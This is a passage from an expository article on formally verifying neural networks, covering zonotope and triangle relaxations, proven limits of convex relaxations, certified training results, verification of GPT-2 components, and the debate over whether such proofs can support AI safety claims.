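Each formula covers the whole interval [0, 1]. The shared symbol ε₁ cancels in the difference, leaving 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The confidence condition also has to become linear. If the chosen class has probability above τ, every other class has probability below 1 − τ, so the chosen output exceeds every other output by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9 this margin is about 2.2. A linear programming solver then searches the final zonotopes for a pair that meets the margins with two different labels. If no such pair exists for any two labels, the property holds.

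An earlier tool for confidence-based global robustness had handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs. The new tool, TwoSafe, proved the asymmetric property for the 300-ReLU ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.001. The proof took 182 seconds for τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds for τ = 0.7. For τ = 0.6, TwoSafe did not finish within its two-hour limit, although it proved the symmetric property in 6,914 seconds. The faster proofs establish weaker claims because a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to check.

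A "global" proof covers only the inputs within a chosen box. For a 500-ReLU network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor measurements, the box is the full normalised input space. For the ACAS Xu network, the box is much smaller, and three of the five inputs, after scaling to [−1, 1], vary by less than 0.08 within it.

### What the theorem leaves out

A proof applies only to the region and the formula the engineer wrote down. The example network satisfies y ≤ 1.6 on the unit square, but at (2, 0) its output is 2. A robustness proof for a digit with ε = 0.1 does not apply to the same digit moved one pixel to the left. Proving a property for many boxes does not prove it for the inputs between them.

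The formula may also omit much of what the engineer cares about. A classifier that labels every image "8" is locally robust everywhere but useless. Engineers can add requirements, such as correct labels on a test set, but the verifier checks only those expressed mathematically. The ACAS Xu rule above concerns a score. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors, how the aircraft respond to the advice, and what the other pilot does, none of which appears in the formula. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers.

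Over-approximation also cannot prove that some input produces a desired output, whatever formula is chosen, because that output may be one of the extra members of the computed set. For example, if an over-approximation of an ACAS Xu network's outputs includes a sharp left turn, an engineer still cannot tell from it whether the network ever advises one. A single test run that produces the advice would prove that it does, and other techniques use bounds to prove that violations exist. However, an over-approximation can prove that every input in a region produces a desired output, because this means ruling out all other outputs.

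### How far the proofs cover language models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. For many safety claims, the natural input region would be all texts up to a certain length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of such texts grows exponentially with length. A sound verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to query it on every one. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Abstract interpretation uses the model's weights, so this lower limit on queries does not apply to it, but it needs a region that one of its shapes can enclose without including too much else. Researchers commonly choose a small box around the embeddings of one text.

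The layers of a language model are also harder to bound. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is unrelated to the abstract transformers of the analysis. Its attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the text. The model computes the weights by multiplying pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, then normalising the results so that they add up to 1. The rules for affine maps and ReLUs do not cover these operations. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report that a new family of bounds verifies many robustness properties that existing methods cannot.

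*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more expressive kind of zonotope to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. This zonotope's formulas can contain products of noise symbols, and the analysis can impose constraints on them, including that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But since the weights must add up to 1 and their lower bounds already do, they can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first is the largest.

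Among other properties, they checked whether the token with the largest attention weight stays the same throughout the box. They also searched for violations with random samples and gradient-based attacks. The share of cases in which this search found no violations is an upper limit on the share that any sound method could prove.

| Attention layer | Half-width of box | Certified | No violation found by search | Time per sample |
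|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | about 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 2,700 seconds |

The first-layer analysis can distinguish components that behave similarly on individual texts. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues analyzed both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name, using a half-width of 0.0005. They certified one head's attention on every sentence and the other's on only one sentence.

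They also certified GPT-2's next-token predictions. With a half-width of 0.002, the predicted token provably kept a higher score than the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 texts, and a higher score than every other token in the vocabulary for 20 of them.

These boxes have half-widths of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token, so they contain no text other than the original. The certificates therefore cover small disturbances to the vectors, not changes of wording. The first-layer results in the table rest entirely on derived bounds. For later layers and for the next token, the analysis estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Samples can miss the worst case, so these results lack the guarantee that the induction argument gives, although Zhang's group describes all its certificates as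 sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. The group also derives an error bound that needs no samples, but it is looser.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify a different claim about language models. Researchers who want to understand a model often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, and then interpret the simpler network. Ladner and Althoff subtract the two networks' outputs and use a verifier to prove that no coordinate of the difference exceeds δ for any input in a region:

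|layer(h) − imitation(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H.

This is an output-range limit on a combined network. The region H should contain every vector that could reach the layer after synonym substitutions in a sentence. On GPT-2, the provable δ was below 1 for one type of imitation at layer 1, but it grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds don't explain all of the increase. Training the imitation to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the provable δ by about 90% at layer 6.

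Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They therefore construct H separately at each layer, as the smallest convex set containing vectors computed for that layer, instead of propagating the input region through all earlier layers. Each proof is valid for its own H, but the proofs do not combine into one about the original sentences, because H may not contain every vector the earlier layers can produce.

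### Whether such proofs can support claims about AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most prominent case for mathematical guarantees. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss a serious failure that an adversary later finds. They propose combining a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model is needed because most harms are consequences of a system's outputs. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it.

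"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people want in every context. The properties in this section belong to level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The GPT-2 results support his claim about current tools, since the models had only 124 million and 355 million parameters and the boxes were tiny. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a way to avoid analysing the weights directly. An automated tool extracts the algorithm that a network has learned and writes it as a conventional program, which a person or machine then proves correct. His example is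 a network that adds numbers, which he calls a toy. It doesn't show whether a large language model's behaviour can be written as a program short enough to verify.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. He favours formal verification as one method among several, but would rather spend the effort on analysing specific threats. Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

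Defenders of the proposal reply that the critics demand too much. Martinez Suñe points out that it does not require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

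Human behaviour is the hardest thing to over-approximate. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology. Another dismisses as "risible" the claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. Dalrymple's group suggests having the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This is the same containment argument that the verifier uses for outputs. If the set contains everything people might do, the proof remains valid even if the set also contains things they would never do. But if the set is so large that it includes a harmful response to almost any advice, the verifier cannot prove that any useful chatbot is safe.

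## How precision is lost, and the proven limits of convex relaxations

An over-approximation can include unreachable outputs for two reasons. The analysis can drop a relation between neurons and then combine values that never occur together. It can also enclose a non-convex set in a convex shape, which adds points that the network never reaches. Several theorems prove limits on the precision of convex relaxations, and the strongest covers every convex relaxation that handles only a fixed fraction of a network's layers at a time.

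### Dropped relations and convex enclosures

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example of precision lost when a relaxation omits the relation between two neurons. The network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so its output is always 0. Interval analysis puts each ReLU in [0, 1] and the difference in [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation links each ReLU to x but not to the other ReLU. At x = 0 it allows each ReLU any value from 0 to 0.5, so the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A relaxation that encloses both ReLUs in one shape preserves their equality and returns exactly 0.

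The example network loses precision in the same way, because the chord h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5 relates h₂ only to z₂ = x₁ − x₂. A relaxation that also relates h₂ to x₂ can add the inequality

h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

On the unit square, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, because h₂ is either 0 or x₁ − x₂ and neither exceeds 1 − x₂. So y = x₂ + h₂ ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum.

The other cause of loss remains even if the analysis keeps every linear relation. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. An affine map turns a convex set into a convex set, but a ReLU can turn one into a set that is not convex. For example, a layer might compute u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) follows a bent line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this line, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle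 with those three corners. The triangle includes (1, 0.5), the midpoint between the line's two ends, which no input produces. Boxes, zonotopes and all shapes described by linear inequalities are convex, so any of them that contains the bent line also contains (1, 0.5).

### How the error grows with depth

The size of a relaxation depends on the bounds computed for earlier layers, so loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in later layers looser still, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out. At z = 0, the chord lies −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU. If the true range of z is [−1, 1], this gap is 0.5. If the analysis has computed [−2, 2] instead, the gap is 1. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, so the analysis relaxes a neuron it could have treated exactly.

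Copies of the example network show how quickly the error can grow. Two copies compute the larger of x₁ and x₂ and the larger of x₃ and x₄. A third copy takes these two results, m₁ and m₂, as its inputs and computes the largest of all four numbers. If every input lies in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds m₁ and m₂ by 1.5 each, as before.
2. The difference m₁ − m₂ then appears to range over [−1.5, 1.5], so the chord is 0.5(m₁ − m₂) + 0.75.
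3. The output is at most m₂ + 0.5(m₁ − m₂) + 0.75 = 0.5(m₁ + m₂) + 0.75, which is at most 2.25.

Each further level multiplies the bound by 1.5. Finding the largest of 1,024 inputs takes ten levels, so the bound grows to about 57.7, while the true maximum is still 1. Interval analysis doubles its bound at every level and ends at 1,024.

### Limits of interval analysis

An engineer can sometimes avoid such losses by choosing a different network for the same task, because two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that choosing a different network is not always enough for interval analysis, even with a dataset of three numbers.

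The dataset gives −2 a negative label, 0 a positive label and 2 a negative label. A network f classifies a number by the sign of its output. The points are 2 apart, so boxes of half-width less than 1 around them do not overlap. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable on this dataset if interval analysis proves the correct sign on every such box. One candidate is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

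which equals 1 − |x|. It classifies every point of every box correctly. On the box [−a, a], however, each ReLU has the range [0, a], so interval analysis puts the output in [1 − 2a, 1]. This proves that f is positive only for a < 0.5, although f is positive for every a < 1.

Other networks do better than this one, but by Mirman's theorem no ReLU network of any size or shape is completely provable on the three points. The proof has three steps:

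1. Suppose that a network f is completely provable. Then f is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0, because f is continuous.
2. If a network gives the same output v at two different inputs, interval analysis already includes v in its result for some smaller interval strictly between them. Mirman and colleagues prove this by induction over the operations that make up a network.
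3. Hence some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) has a computed range that includes 0. A box of half-width less than 1 contains this interval, so the analysis cannot prove that f is positive on that box.

For the candidate above, the smaller interval in step 2 is [−0.5, 0.5]. To return to 0 at both ends, the network must add rising terms to falling terms, and interval analysis combines the extreme values of both.

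This theorem concerns boxes that come arbitrarily close to touching. Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer, which applies even to small boxes. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, labelled alternately 1 and −1, and the network must output each label exactly. Each point is the centre of a box with half-width α, where α is between 0 and 1. Once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, interval analysis cannot prove all the boxes correct for any such network. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

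Such a network can still be robust. Mirman and colleagues construct one by summing one tent-shaped function per data point, with height 1 or −1 according to the label. Each tent consists of three ReLUs whose slopes, for points 2 apart, are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. To the right of the tent the slopes cancel, so the tent adds nothing to the output. But interval analysis adds the magnitudes of the slopes, so every tent wholly to the left of a box of half-width a adds 2a to the half-width of the computed range. For a = 0.1, five such tents add 1, enough for the range to include 0. The general proof shows that every one-hidden-layer network for this dataset accumulates slopes in a similar way, because its output has to keep reversing direction.

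### The convex barrier for single neurons

Linear bounds are precise enough for the three points. On the box [−a, a], the chords of the candidate network give the upper bounds ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5a and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5a. These bounds sum to a, so f(x) ≥ 1 − a, which is exact. More generally, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every convex or concave piecewise linear function of one input, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact triangle bounds on every interval. The same is true for versions of DeepPoly that always use the same lower line. Interval analysis achieves this for functions that only rise or only fall, but not for all convex ones.

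All methods that relax one ReLU at a time, using only that ReLU's own input, share a limit on precision. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph, so no such method can give a tighter bound than a linear programming solver that uses the full triangle for every neuron. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, and also to dual methods, which turn the network's equations into penalties and obtain a valid bound from any choice of penalties. Salman and colleagues prove that the best choice gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation.

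They then measured how far the ceiling is from the exact answer. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, because reaching the ceiling requires solving two linear programs for every neuron. The experiments estimated the robust error, the share of test images for which some input in the box gets a wrong label, of classifiers for handwritten digits. Successful attacks give a lower limit on this error, and proofs of robustness give an upper limit. The figures below are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each.

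| Training | ε | Lower limit: attack | Upper limit: exact solver | Upper limit: full triangle | Upper limit: fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial inputs | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On certified bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

With an hour for each image, the exact solver settled every image only for the network trained on certified bounds, so its upper limit may still be too high in the other two rows. For the network trained on adversarial inputs, the solver proved about 66% of the images robust, and the full triangle relaxation about 38%. So the test set includes at least 27% of images that are robust but that no method under the barrier can prove robust. Solving the relaxation as well as possible lowered the upper limit by only about 10 percentage points compared with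 the fast bounds.

Salman and colleagues also estimated how far an image can change before an adversarial input exists. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest distortion at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest at which the relaxations could prove that no adversarial input exists. The comparison used only ten images per dataset because it required so much computation. Some of the gap may come from attacks that missed the nearest adversarial input.

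The measurements leave open whether a better choice of network could bring the triangle relaxation down to the exact answer. Baader and colleagues prove that with two inputs it cannot, even for the larger of two numbers. No finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each ReLU in a finite network can switch on or off along only finitely many line segments. Some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ therefore has a small square around it in which every ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
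2. On this square, the whole network reduces to b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the reduction does not loosen the triangle bounds.
3. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which on the unit square is the example network.
4. Its triangle bound on the unit square is 1.5 and its true maximum is 1. On a smaller square along the diagonal the same error appears at a smaller scale.

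On a square of side s, the error in the last step is s/2. The theorem guarantees an error on some box, but that box may be tiny, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the error over the region an engineer cares about.

A relaxation can get past Salman's barrier while still treating ReLUs one at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents one that bounds a ReLU's output using all the individual inputs to its weighted sum, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only the sum. For the example network, this kind of relaxation yields h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, the inequality that made the bound exact. In experiments on standard test networks, a fast algorithm based on the new relaxation proved more properties than the best possible method subject to the barrier.

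### Relaxing whole layers at once

A relaxation can go further and enclose all the neurons of a layer jointly. The most precise version computes the convex hull of all pairs of inputs and outputs of the layer, so it keeps every linear relation among them. Mao and colleagues prove that this is still not enough, because a convex hull can contain points that the network never reaches. Their example takes two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

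u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

The inputs to the two first-layer ReLUs add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If both inputs are positive, u₁ + u₂ is also at most 1. Otherwise, at least one of u₁ and u₂ is 0, and the other can be as large as 2. The reachable set of the first layer is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

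In the triangle, u₁ and u₂ are both at most 1, so f = 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1. On the arm from (1, 0) to (2, 0), f = (u₁ − 1) + 1 = u₁, which is also at least 1, and the other arm is symmetric. The true minimum is 1, which the network attains, for example, at the input (−1, 0), where u₁ = u₂ = 0.5.

The tips of the arms, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are both reachable, so every convex set that contains the reachable set also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. The relaxation of the later layers cannot remove this point, because a sound relaxation must cover every point of the convex set it receives from the first layer. The lower bound on f is therefore at most 0, so the relaxation cannot prove the true property f ≥ 0.5.

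A similar construction makes the error as large as one likes. Take the layer from the beginning of this section, u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), whose reachable pairs form a bent line, and follow it with

f = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

where T is any positive number. On the part of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), u₂ is 0, so the second term alone equals T. On the part from (1, 0) to (2, 1), u₁ − 1 equals u₂, so f = 2T(u₂ + |u₂ − 0.5|), which is at least T. The true minimum is T. But the convex hull contains (1, 0.5), where f = 0, so the computed minimum is at most 0 and the error is at least T.

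Mao and colleagues use this network to prove a general theorem. For every convex input region with more than one point and every number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum that exceeds the computed minimum by at least T. Changing the sign of the output gives the same result for the maximum. Because rescaling the output alone can enlarge this gap, they also prove that the relative error of such relaxations has no upper limit.

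A relaxation could also enclose several consecutive layers jointly. Enclosing all the layers at once would give exact bounds, because the convex hull of a set of outputs has the same minimum and maximum as the set itself. But computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that for any fraction below 1, such as 90% of the layers, there are networks for which every relaxation that encloses at most that fraction at a time gives inexact bounds. The error can again be arbitrarily large.

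The proof takes a network like the one above and adds identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the part that bends the set and the part that is smallest at an unreachable point. Suppose the two parts have five layers in total and the relaxation can handle 90% of the network's layers at a time. Adding 55 identity layers makes a 60-layer network, of which the relaxation can handle 54 consecutive layers at a time. No group of 54 consecutive layers includes layers from both parts, so the second part still receives the convex hull with its unreachable points.

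Nobody would build such a network for practical use, but the theorem rules out a convex relaxation that is always exact without enclosing the whole network. It does not show how large the error is for trained networks. Mao and colleagues, who have checked their proofs by computer, extend the result to networks with other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent.

### Why exact and nearly exact bounds are still possible

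Some positive theorems seem to contradict these limits. The most striking is a 2020 result, restated by Baader and colleagues. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within ε of the function's true minimum and maximum there. Every such function therefore has a close ReLU approximation on which interval analysis, the least precise method in this field, is almost exact.

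On the three-point dataset, this theorem implies that for each half-width below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99, there is a network that interval analysis proves correct on all three boxes. The network can differ for each half-width, whereas Mirman's theorem excludes only a single network that works for every half-width below 1. The approximation theorem is also consistent with the limit for one hidden layer, because its networks can have more layers, and with the result about the maximum, which rules out exact bounds but permits arbitrarily small errors. Mao's theorem gives, for each relaxation, a network with poor bounds, but another network that computes the same function may have good ones.

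Extra neurons can even make the bounds exact on a chosen region. For the example network, let

y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − y).

This caps y at 1. Since y never exceeds 1 on the unit square, y′ equals y there. Interval analysis puts y in [0, 2], then 1 − y in [−1, 1], the new ReLU in [0, 1], and y′ in [0, 1], which is the exact range.

Mao and colleagues use this kind of clipping to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the joint relaxation of each layer is exact on a given region. They acknowledge that the method is impractical, because the clipping requires knowing the true minimum and maximum in advance. In the example, the new bound proves y′ ≤ 1. This shows that y ≤ 1 only if clipping left the output unchanged, and confirming that requires already knowing that y ≤ 1.

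They contrast their theorem with Baader's result that triangle bounds cannot be exact for the maximum, but the two theorems address different problems. Clipping gives exact bounds on one region, where the example shows that intervals with clipping are exact too, whereas Baader's result concerns exact bounds on every box. On the smaller square [0, 0.5]², for instance, clipping at 1 has no effect, and the triangle bound is 0.75 while the true maximum is 0.5. Joint relaxation does have an advantage here, since it bounds x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) exactly on every box without clipping.

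Dividing the input region also restores exactness. In the network with the bent line, the inputs from −1 to 0 produce one straight segment and those from 0 to 1 another. Each segment is convex, so the joint relaxation adds no unreachable pairs and finds the true minimum T in both halves. Mao and colleagues prove that this works for any ReLU network if the set of values on each piece stays convex through all the layers. The barrier theorems do not apply because the union of two convex sets need not be convex. The number of pieces needed for exactness can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. In Mao and colleagues' worst-case comparison, joint relaxations never need more pieces than single-neuron relaxations, and for some networks they need exponentially fewer.

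### Training networks for provability

Since the bounds depend so much on the network, researchers can also train a network to have tight bounds. This is called certified training. For an image with the correct label t, the usual training loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(fⱼ − fₜ)), where the sum covers all wrong labels j.

The loss rises whenever one of the differences fⱼ − fₜ rises. Certified training replaces each difference with its computed upper bound over the box, so the certified loss is at least as large as the loss at the worst input in the box. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference is −2 at the image itself but its upper bound over the box is 1. The ordinary loss is about 0.13 and the certified loss is about 1.31. The bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower the certified loss. Once the upper bound is negative, the analysis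 has proved the image robust.

Training a network on certified bounds can bring the triangle relaxation's upper bound close to the true robust error. In Salman's measurements, the upper bound for a network trained this way was 17.24%, and the true robust error was 14.45%. For the network trained on adversarial inputs with the same ε, the upper bound was 61.59%, although the attack found errors for only 15.86% of the images.

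Although interval bounds are the loosest, Baader and colleagues report that training with them consistently produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. They cite research that attributes this to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights, which makes the loss from tighter relaxations harder for gradient descent to minimise. But training with intervals also restricts the network severely. Interval bounds are tight only if the network rarely relies on large terms that cancel, and this restriction makes the network classify ordinary images less accurately.

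Current figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of an annual contest between verifiers. One of the contest's benchmarks uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the interval loss with the loss on adversarial inputs. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct throughout the box.

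| Images and half-width of box | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
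| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

When Mirman and colleagues wrote in 2021, the best ordinary classifiers already exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks trained to be provably robust at a half-width of 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, have a standard accuracy at least 10 percentage points lower, and those trained for 8/255 are more than 35 points lower. Even for these networks, the verifier proves only about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images robust at the smaller half-width and about a third at the larger one.

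These proofs came from α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, rather than from a single pass of interval analysis. It also splits problems into parts, and it had 1,000 seconds for each image. The result still depends heavily on computing time. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 labels more images correctly than the network of normal width, but the verifier proved fewer of them robust and ran out of time more than twice as often. If every unfinished image were counted as robust, certified accuracy would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the other.

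Mirman and colleagues argue that their theorems help explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy, but the theorems do not make this gap inevitable. The three-point theorem shows only that proofs cannot succeed at every half-width up to the point where the boxes touch, while certification at 2/255 requires proofs at that half-width alone. If some continuous function classifies all the images in the boxes of half-width 2/255 correctly and by a clear margin, the approximation theorem guarantees that some ReLU network does the same and that interval analysis can prove it correct. That network might be enormous, and gradient descent might never find it. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with joint relaxations could produce more accurate provable networks, but researchers have so far used these relaxations only for verification.

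## Why a failed analysis does not yield an adversarial input

When an over-approximation contains a forbidden output, the verifier returns "unknown". Either some input in the region violates the property, or the property is true and the bound is too loose to prove it. DeepZ's range for the example network is [0, 1.5], so it returns "unknown" both for y ≤ 1.2, which is true, and for y ≤ 0.9, which is false.

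When DeepPoly fails to prove a property, an engineer would like to know whether the network violates the property or the analysis was too imprecise, and which input causes the violation if there is one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* that a failed run gives "very little insight" into either question.

### Two networks with the same bounds

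Consider a second network on the unit square,

y = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂).

The input of the network's only ReLU is never negative, so DeepZ passes the formula through unchanged and gets y = 0.75 + 0.375ε₁ + 0.375ε₂, with range [0, 1.5]. This range is exact, and the network outputs 1.5 at (1, 1). The network violates y ≤ 1.2 wherever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.6, which is 8% of the square.

The example network has the same computed range, but it satisfies y ≤ 1.2 everywhere. A rule that used only the range to decide whether the property was false would give the same answer for both networks, so it would be wrong about one of them.

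A verifier does have more information than the range. It could notice that the second network has no unstable neurons, conclude that the bound is exact, and declare the property false. But this only works if no neuron is unstable. A third network,

y = 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

has one ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 1], just like the unstable ReLU in the example network. DeepZ's formula for its output is

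y = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

which matches the formula for the example network in every coefficient. At (1, 1), however, this network outputs 1.5 and the example network outputs 1. So even the complete output formula does not determine whether y ≤ 1.2 is true.

### Why a forbidden output may have no input behind it

The soundness condition allows the final shape to contain points that no input produces. Each transformer encloses the results of one layer, and the next transformer treats the reachable and unreachable points of that enclosure alike. By the last layer, the analysis has no record of which points came from actual inputs.

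A zonotope keeps a partial link to the inputs. For the example network's formula to reach 1.5, all three noise symbols must equal 1. The symbols ε₁ and ε₂ describe the inputs, and setting both to 1 gives the input (1, 1). The symbol ε₃ instead describes the height of h₂ within the parallelogram. The analysis lets this height vary freely, but in the actual network the inputs determine it. At (1, 1), h₂ is 0, which corresponds to ε₃ = −1 and an output of 1. In the third network, the same input makes ε₃ equal to 1, so the network actually outputs 1.5.

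The choice of transformer can determine whether a forbidden point appears at all. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a small two-class network that scores class B higher than class A on the whole unit square. The zonotope computed with AI²'s ReLU rule nevertheless includes the point (1.2, 1.2), where the two scores tie. If the analysis keeps the two parts that this rule joins separate, it excludes that point and the proof succeeds. DeepZ's rule would also succeed, since it gives a lower bound of 0.1 on B's score minus A's, which is the exact minimum.

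Finding an input that produces a forbidden output would require inverting the network, which means starting from the output and computing which inputs lead to it, and the forward analysis does not do this.

### Inputs from a linear program

Some relaxations do return an input. A linear programming solver that maximises y over the triangle relaxation finds values for all the variables, including the inputs x₁ and x₂. For the example network, the solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1, with h₂ = 0.5 and a relaxed output of 1.5.

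The point (1, 1) is a valid input, but running the network on it gives h₂ = 0 and y = 1, which refutes y ≤ 0.9. For y ≤ 1.2, the point is a spurious counterexample, because it violates the bound in the relaxation but not in the network.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) finds the candidate without a solver, using the linear bounds that a method such as CROWN or DeepPoly has already computed. It sets each input with a positive coefficient in the upper bound to the top of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom. The upper bound for the example network is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, so the candidate is again (1, 1). This takes almost no extra time, whereas linear programming solvers usually run on the CPU and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems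 at once on a GPU.

If the candidate turns out to be spurious, the property may still be false. To see this, reduce one output weight of the example network to get

y = 0.6·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The relaxed maximum is 1.1 and again occurs at (1, 1), where the network outputs only 0.6. This point is therefore a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 0.9. The property is still false, because the network outputs 1 at (1, 0), a different corner of the square from the one the solver returned.

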